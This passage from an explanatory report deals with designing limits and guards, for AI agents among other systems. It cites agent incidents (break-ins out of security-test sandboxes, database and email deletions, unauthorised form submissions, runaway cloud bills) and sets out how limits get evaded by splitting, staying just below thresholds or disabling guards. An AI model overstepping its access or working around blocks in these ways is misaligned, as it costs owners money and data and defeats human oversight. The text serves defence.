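A company's own search can reduce the first of these biases. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model runs for signs of internet access, then ran a second scan on the 9.2 million that the first had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much better evidence than a collection of news stories, but the search covered only one company and one type of failure, and a model did the reviewing. An earlier search of about 141,000 runs had missed one of the four incidents.

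Hindsight biases all these verdicts. Once we know the bill was $6,531, a limit of $50, $100 or $500 seems obvious. A fairer test is whether a sensible owner would have thought to limit that quantity before the accident. Many people would think to cap an agent's spending. Fewer would think to cap the calls it makes about one record, or to check whether a storage volume is still in use. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions for the web page test was sensible but omitted the action that caused the trouble.

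The same caution applies to repairs. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report when it tested them on those cases. Passing that test is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop the next accident, which may involve an action nobody has thought to test.

The table applies the four questions to each case. The limits are illustrative, and the estimates for the two bills assume that spending was steady and that the guard had current spending figures.

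| Case | Number outside its normal range | Limit that fits | Harm that would remain | Good work blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent, about $50,000 | Calls about one record | 20 calls per record | About $67, and possibly some bad database changes | Records that need unusually many calls |
| Cloud computers, $6,531 | Cost per hour | $100 in total, reserved in advance | Up to $100 | Scans worth more than $100, until the user raises the cap |
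| PocketOS database | Amount of live data deleted, but not the number of calls | No deletion of a volume used in the past day | Little, if the guard runs at the host | Some deletions of test data, for a day |
| Inbox deletions | Emails deleted per hour | 20 an hour | Up to 20 emails, if the user notices within the hour | Large clean-ups |
| Visa applications | Forms sent to the real website (should be zero) | None outside the practice site | None | None in a practice exercise |
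| False police tip | None | No numerical limit; a ban on forms | None from forms | Searches, bookings and other harmless forms |
| Break-ins during security tests | Outside connections (should be zero) | Stop at the first connection | None, if the guard has its own configuration | None in an isolated exercise |

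## Staying under the limit: splitting, crowding and bypass

People who gain by exceeding a limit often adapt to it. They can split a large action into small ones, choose amounts just below the threshold or turn off the check. Similarly, investors who fear a trading halt sell before it starts. AI systems trained or prompted to finish a task may also work around a block, even when nobody intends harm.

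### How much can pass in small pieces

Suppose a guard allows at most L per action and a person can take N actions a day. Then up to

N × L

can pass each day without an alarm. If a company lets an employee make 40 payments a day of up to $500 each without a second signature, the employee can send out $20,000. The limit blocks one payment of $20,000 but not 40 payments of $500.

With a cumulative cap of C per day, the most that can pass is the smaller of NL and C. A cap of $2,000 reduces the possible loss to $2,000, and splitting no longer helps because the pieces add up to the same total. But the cap works only on actions that the guard counts together. If the employee controls k accounts and the guard keeps a separate total for each, the maximum is

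k × min(NL, C)

With ten accounts, the total is again $20,000. Ten software agents that each have a $2,000 cap and pay from the same bank account can also spend $20,000 between them, so the company should put the cap on the bank account.

Splitting also takes effort, because moving an amount A under a limit of L per action requires at least A/L actions. If each action burdens the person by s, counting time, fees and risk of discovery, the total burden is at least sA/L. Halving the limit doubles this minimum, but it also stops more honest payments.

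### Cash deposits and the $10,000 threshold

US banks have dealt with splitting for decades. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, explains that banks, casinos and some other firms must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury. The deposit still goes ahead, and investigators can search the report later. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023.

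By the mid-1980s, criminals were avoiding the reports by dividing large sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring or smurfing. Congress outlawed this in 1986, according to *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023). A year later the Treasury required banks to count some transactions together. A bank must now treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day.

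The offence depends on the person's purpose. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids causing a bank not to file a required report in order to evade the reporting rules. FindLaw's copy of the section gives a maximum sentence of five years, or ten in aggravated cases. Under the regulation quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*, transactions can count as structuring even if the money does not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

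Someone with $18,000 in cash who deposits $6,000 at each of three banks to avoid a report breaks the law, even though no bank counts more than $6,000. A café that deposits $9,500 every Friday because that is what it earns is acting legally. The law therefore covers splitting that no single bank can see, but only if prosecutors can show that the person meant to avoid the report.

Banks can easily spot simple splitting. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) notes that screening programs check the amount and frequency of deposits across branches. Banks must report suspected structuring as suspicious activity, so splitting can attract more attention than one large deposit made openly. Firms filed about 167 million ordinary reports on large deposits in the ten years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through the Treasury's search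 portal.

In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), but it was also applying a lower one to some businesses. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, reported the same month that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

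GAO calculates that adjusting the $10,000 threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. That would save banks a lot of work, but anyone could then deposit $70,000 in a day without needing to split it. At the border businesses, by contrast, moving $9,900 unreported now takes at least ten transactions instead of one.

### Measuring how amounts crowd below a threshold

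If many people avoid a threshold, transactions pile up just below it and thin out just above. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they use transactions far from the threshold to estimate how many of each size there would normally be, then add the surplus just below the threshold to the shortfall just above it. If they expect 1,000 transactions just below and 800 just above, but find 1,060 and 770, the measure is 60 + 30 = 90 transactions.

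Jensen and colleagues applied this method to Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. The bank uses secret thresholds to select transactions for review. The researchers found no sign of crowding in about 300,000 transactions of two types, mostly from 2019. The bank later abolished one of the thresholds. If people had been avoiding it, the sizes of those transactions should then have changed, but they did not change significantly.

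They also tested the method on simulated data with splitting added. It always detected the splitting when 0.5% of transactions were split. At 0.1%, it missed the splitting in the smaller set of 50,000 transactions, where 49 large transactions had become 106 small ones. A few dozen launderers could therefore have gone unnoticed at the real bank. The method also relies on launderers staying close to the threshold to keep the number of transactions low, so it can miss those who stay far below.

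The Danish result is reasonable evidence that few clients knew the secret thresholds, but we can learn little from it about public ones. In *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, Nershi (2024) studies a public threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros, which triggers a customer check. Nershi uses transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges to measure how users adjust amounts to avoid the check, and then compares how strictly countries enforce the rule. Crowding below the threshold can be a sign of enforcement because people have little reason to avoid a check that never happens.

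### Why workers defeat machine guards

People sometimes disable a limit instead of staying under it. Factory machines have doors, fences and light barriers to keep hands away from moving parts, and many of the doors have an interlock that stops the machine when they open. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated how often and why workers in German metalworking firms defeat these guards.

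The full report from DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, describes two questionnaires. In the general one, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated that workers had permanently or temporarily defeated nearly 37% of guards. Safety specialists employed by the firms put the share at just under a third. These are estimates, since nobody counted the guards. For the detailed questionnaire, inspectors recorded 202 cases in which they found a defeated guard or staff pointed one out, and asked the operators for their reasons.

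Most reasons for defeating guards had to do with getting the work done. In the general survey, 43% of the answers concerned time, such as working faster or pressure to produce more. About a quarter of the operators in the detailed survey mentioned working faster, and many wanted a better view of the process. In 30–40% of the cases where workers had defeated a guard for automatic operation or set-up, the machine offered no safe way to do that work.

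In most of these answers, the guard worked as designed but slowed or stopped something the operator had to do, such as watching a tool move during set-up. Few describe a spurious trip. To the operator, a stop by a working guard is a nuisance just as a false alarm is, and nearly a third regarded the guard as harassment.

Workers took 12 minutes on average to defeat the guard, and in three-quarters of cases they needed no special tool or key. When they had defeated it for a particular task, they left it disabled during automatic operation in 69% of cases. A guard that blocked legitimate work was therefore often missing later, when it might have prevented an injury.

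A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, shows that the problem persists. The 839 respondents, mostly safety specialists surveyed between 2020 and 2022, estimated that workers defeat guards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. They most often said this happens during troubleshooting (63.3%), set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%).

The drop from 37% to 27% is not good evidence of progress, because the older figure is a share of guards in metalworking and the newer one a share of machines in all industries. In wood and metal firms, the newer estimate is 39.6%. Still, 57.3% of respondents thought the practice had become less common over the past decade.

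Disabling even a small share of guards makes them much less reliable overall. Suppose a guard stops 99% of dangerous movements when it is switched on, but workers have permanently disabled it on 10% of machines. If all the machines are equally dangerous, the guards stop only about 89% of dangerous movements, and the share missed rises from 1% to about 11%. A better sensor could not make up for this, because even a perfect one would stop only 90%.

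### The worst deviation that raises no alarm

Engineers who protect industrial plants often assume an adversary who knows the limit and always stays below it. Every guard has a detection rate of zero against such an adversary, so Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, measure how far the adversary can push a process per unit of time without raising an alarm. They compare this with the average time between false alarms, because otherwise a guard with a very tight threshold would always look best.

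Both kinds of guard in their comparison check each reading against a prediction. A single-step test looks only at the current difference and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, τ. An adversary can therefore add τ at every step, and if these deviations add up, the total after n steps is

nτ

Against a cumulative-sum detector with a slack of δ and a threshold of h, the adversary can add h + δ once, but only δ at each later step. The total after n steps is

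h + nδ

The kettle shop's refund checks show the difference. With 30 good refunds a day and a ceiling of 50, τ is 20. The shop's detector has a δ of 3 and an h of 20. The table gives the largest number of bad refunds that would raise no alarm if there were exactly 30 good ones every day.

| Days | Ceiling of 50 a day | Cumulative-sum detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 23 |
| 7 | 140 | 41 |
| 30 | 600 | 110 |
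| 365 | 7,300 | 1,115 |

After a month, the worst hidden loss is $24,000 with the ceiling and $4,400 with the detector. The detector allows a slightly larger loss on the first day, so the shop should use both.

For a fair comparison, the two tests should also have the same false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how to set this rate for both tests before calculating the most damage an attack could do undetected. Urbina and colleagues found that, at the same false-alarm rate, cumulative tests limited the damage better than the single-step tests used in most earlier research.

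Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on a tank in a small water treatment plant, where false readings could make the tank overflow. With the single-step test, preventing an overflow required a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented an overflow with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. They consider this rate tolerable, but it is more than eight false alarms a day, and operators might well start to ignore the alarms.

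A better prediction also helps. In another part of the plant, an adversary could make the water dangerously acidic in less than three minutes when the check used the simpler models of the process, but needed more than five when it used the most detailed one. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely. The bound h + nδ also keeps growing until someone notices, so a plant needs a measurement the adversary can't falsify as well. For the shop, this could be a monthly count of the kettles customers have actually sent back.

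These bounds describe the worst case, and some are loose. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of such measures, notes that one published bound on hidden damage may be higher than what an adversary could achieve. A loose bound is still useful for deciding whether a guard is good enough, but less useful for choosing between two guards.

### Secret and random limits

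If people don't know the limit, they can't aim just below it. The lack of crowding at Spar Nord fits this. But employees know the thresholds, and Jensen and colleagues point to cases in which bank staff helped criminals launder money. Each refusal also gives outsiders a clue about the limit. Secrecy also hurts honest users, who can't plan around the limit or find out why the guard stopped them.

A random limit is harder to leak. If the threshold for each payment varies between $5,000 and $10,000, nobody can know in advance whether a $7,500 payment will pass. But any payment below $5,000 still passes, so the random limit mainly forces people to split payments into smaller pieces.

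Random checks at every size leave no safe amount. If a bank reviews a share p of all deposits, the chance that it reviews at least one of n pieces is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of deposits are checked at random, someone who splits $100,000 into ten deposits has a 26% chance of having at least one checked. Splitting it into a hundred raises that chance to 95%, so finer splitting is riskier. But each deposit looks normal, and a reviewer who sees only one may approve it. Random checks also take a lot of work. Reviewing 3% of a million refunds at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

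### Counting together and limiting the outcome

Counting related actions together deals with splitting more directly, but it requires a way to tell which actions are related. GAO found that the rules for adding up cash transactions were sometimes unclear to the firms that must apply them. Some law enforcement agencies also complained about large combined reports on unrelated people. Splitting still works if the guard links too few actions, but linking too many causes false alarms about people with no connection to each other.

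A limit on the outcome works without identifying who is behind each action. The shop could stop all automatic refunds once they exceed 5% of the month's sales, however many agents or accounts were involved. But much of the harm may be done before the outcome is visible, as with Citigroup's mistaken sale, which was finally discovered from account figures. A shared limit also lets one dishonest customer use up the allowance and delay everyone else's refunds, so it works better as a second barrier behind limits on individual accounts.

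### Reviewing overrides and removing the reason for them

Reviewers can use a log of overrides to see which limits people evade and which ones obstruct good work. They should also review changes to the limits, since Citigroup staff loosened a threshold during the pandemic and nobody looked at it again for two years. In the newer German survey, 72.4% of respondents favored intelligent safeguards, which include control systems that detect when someone has bypassed a guard.

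But a log helps only if somebody reads it and objects. In that survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware of a defeated guard. Companies that tolerated defeating guards had defeated guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% at other companies. Accidents from defeated guards had happened in 36.8% of the tolerant companies and 17.9% of the others. Tolerance probably explains part of the difference, though companies with more dangerous or awkward machines may also be more likely to tolerate defeated guards.

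Punishing the workers would leave many of them with a job they can't do safely. The German insurers' *Stop defeating* campaign explains that people see guards as a nuisance when the safety design doesn't fit how they use the machine. A slow set-up mode that lets an operator watch the tool with the door open removes much of the reason to disable the interlock. Similarly, people will go on splitting large but legitimate payments to stay under a limit unless getting them approved is quicker.

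### What a limit still achieves when people game it

Someone who stays just under a limit still does less harm than they could without it. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) makes this point about detectors in industrial plants, which restrict what an attacker can do without being detected. It also warns that simple fixed rules, such as a maximum pressure, give little or no protection if the attacker can falsify the reading.

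With a cumulative cap, the total loss depends on how long the abuse goes unnoticed. An employee who steals $2,000 every working day can take about $500,000 in a year. If an auditor checks the accounts every week and spots the theft, the loss is at most $10,000. Without the cap, the employee could take everything before the first audit, and the theft could go on for years if nobody audited the accounts.

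This argument supports keeping a limit that people can game, provided it covers the running total and counts all their accounts together. The argument doesn't apply to a limit that people can switch off. An interlock with a bridged switch doesn't reduce the force of the press, and it may increase the danger if a colleague assumes it still works. In the older German survey, 5% of operators didn't know that someone had defeated a guard on the machine they were using.
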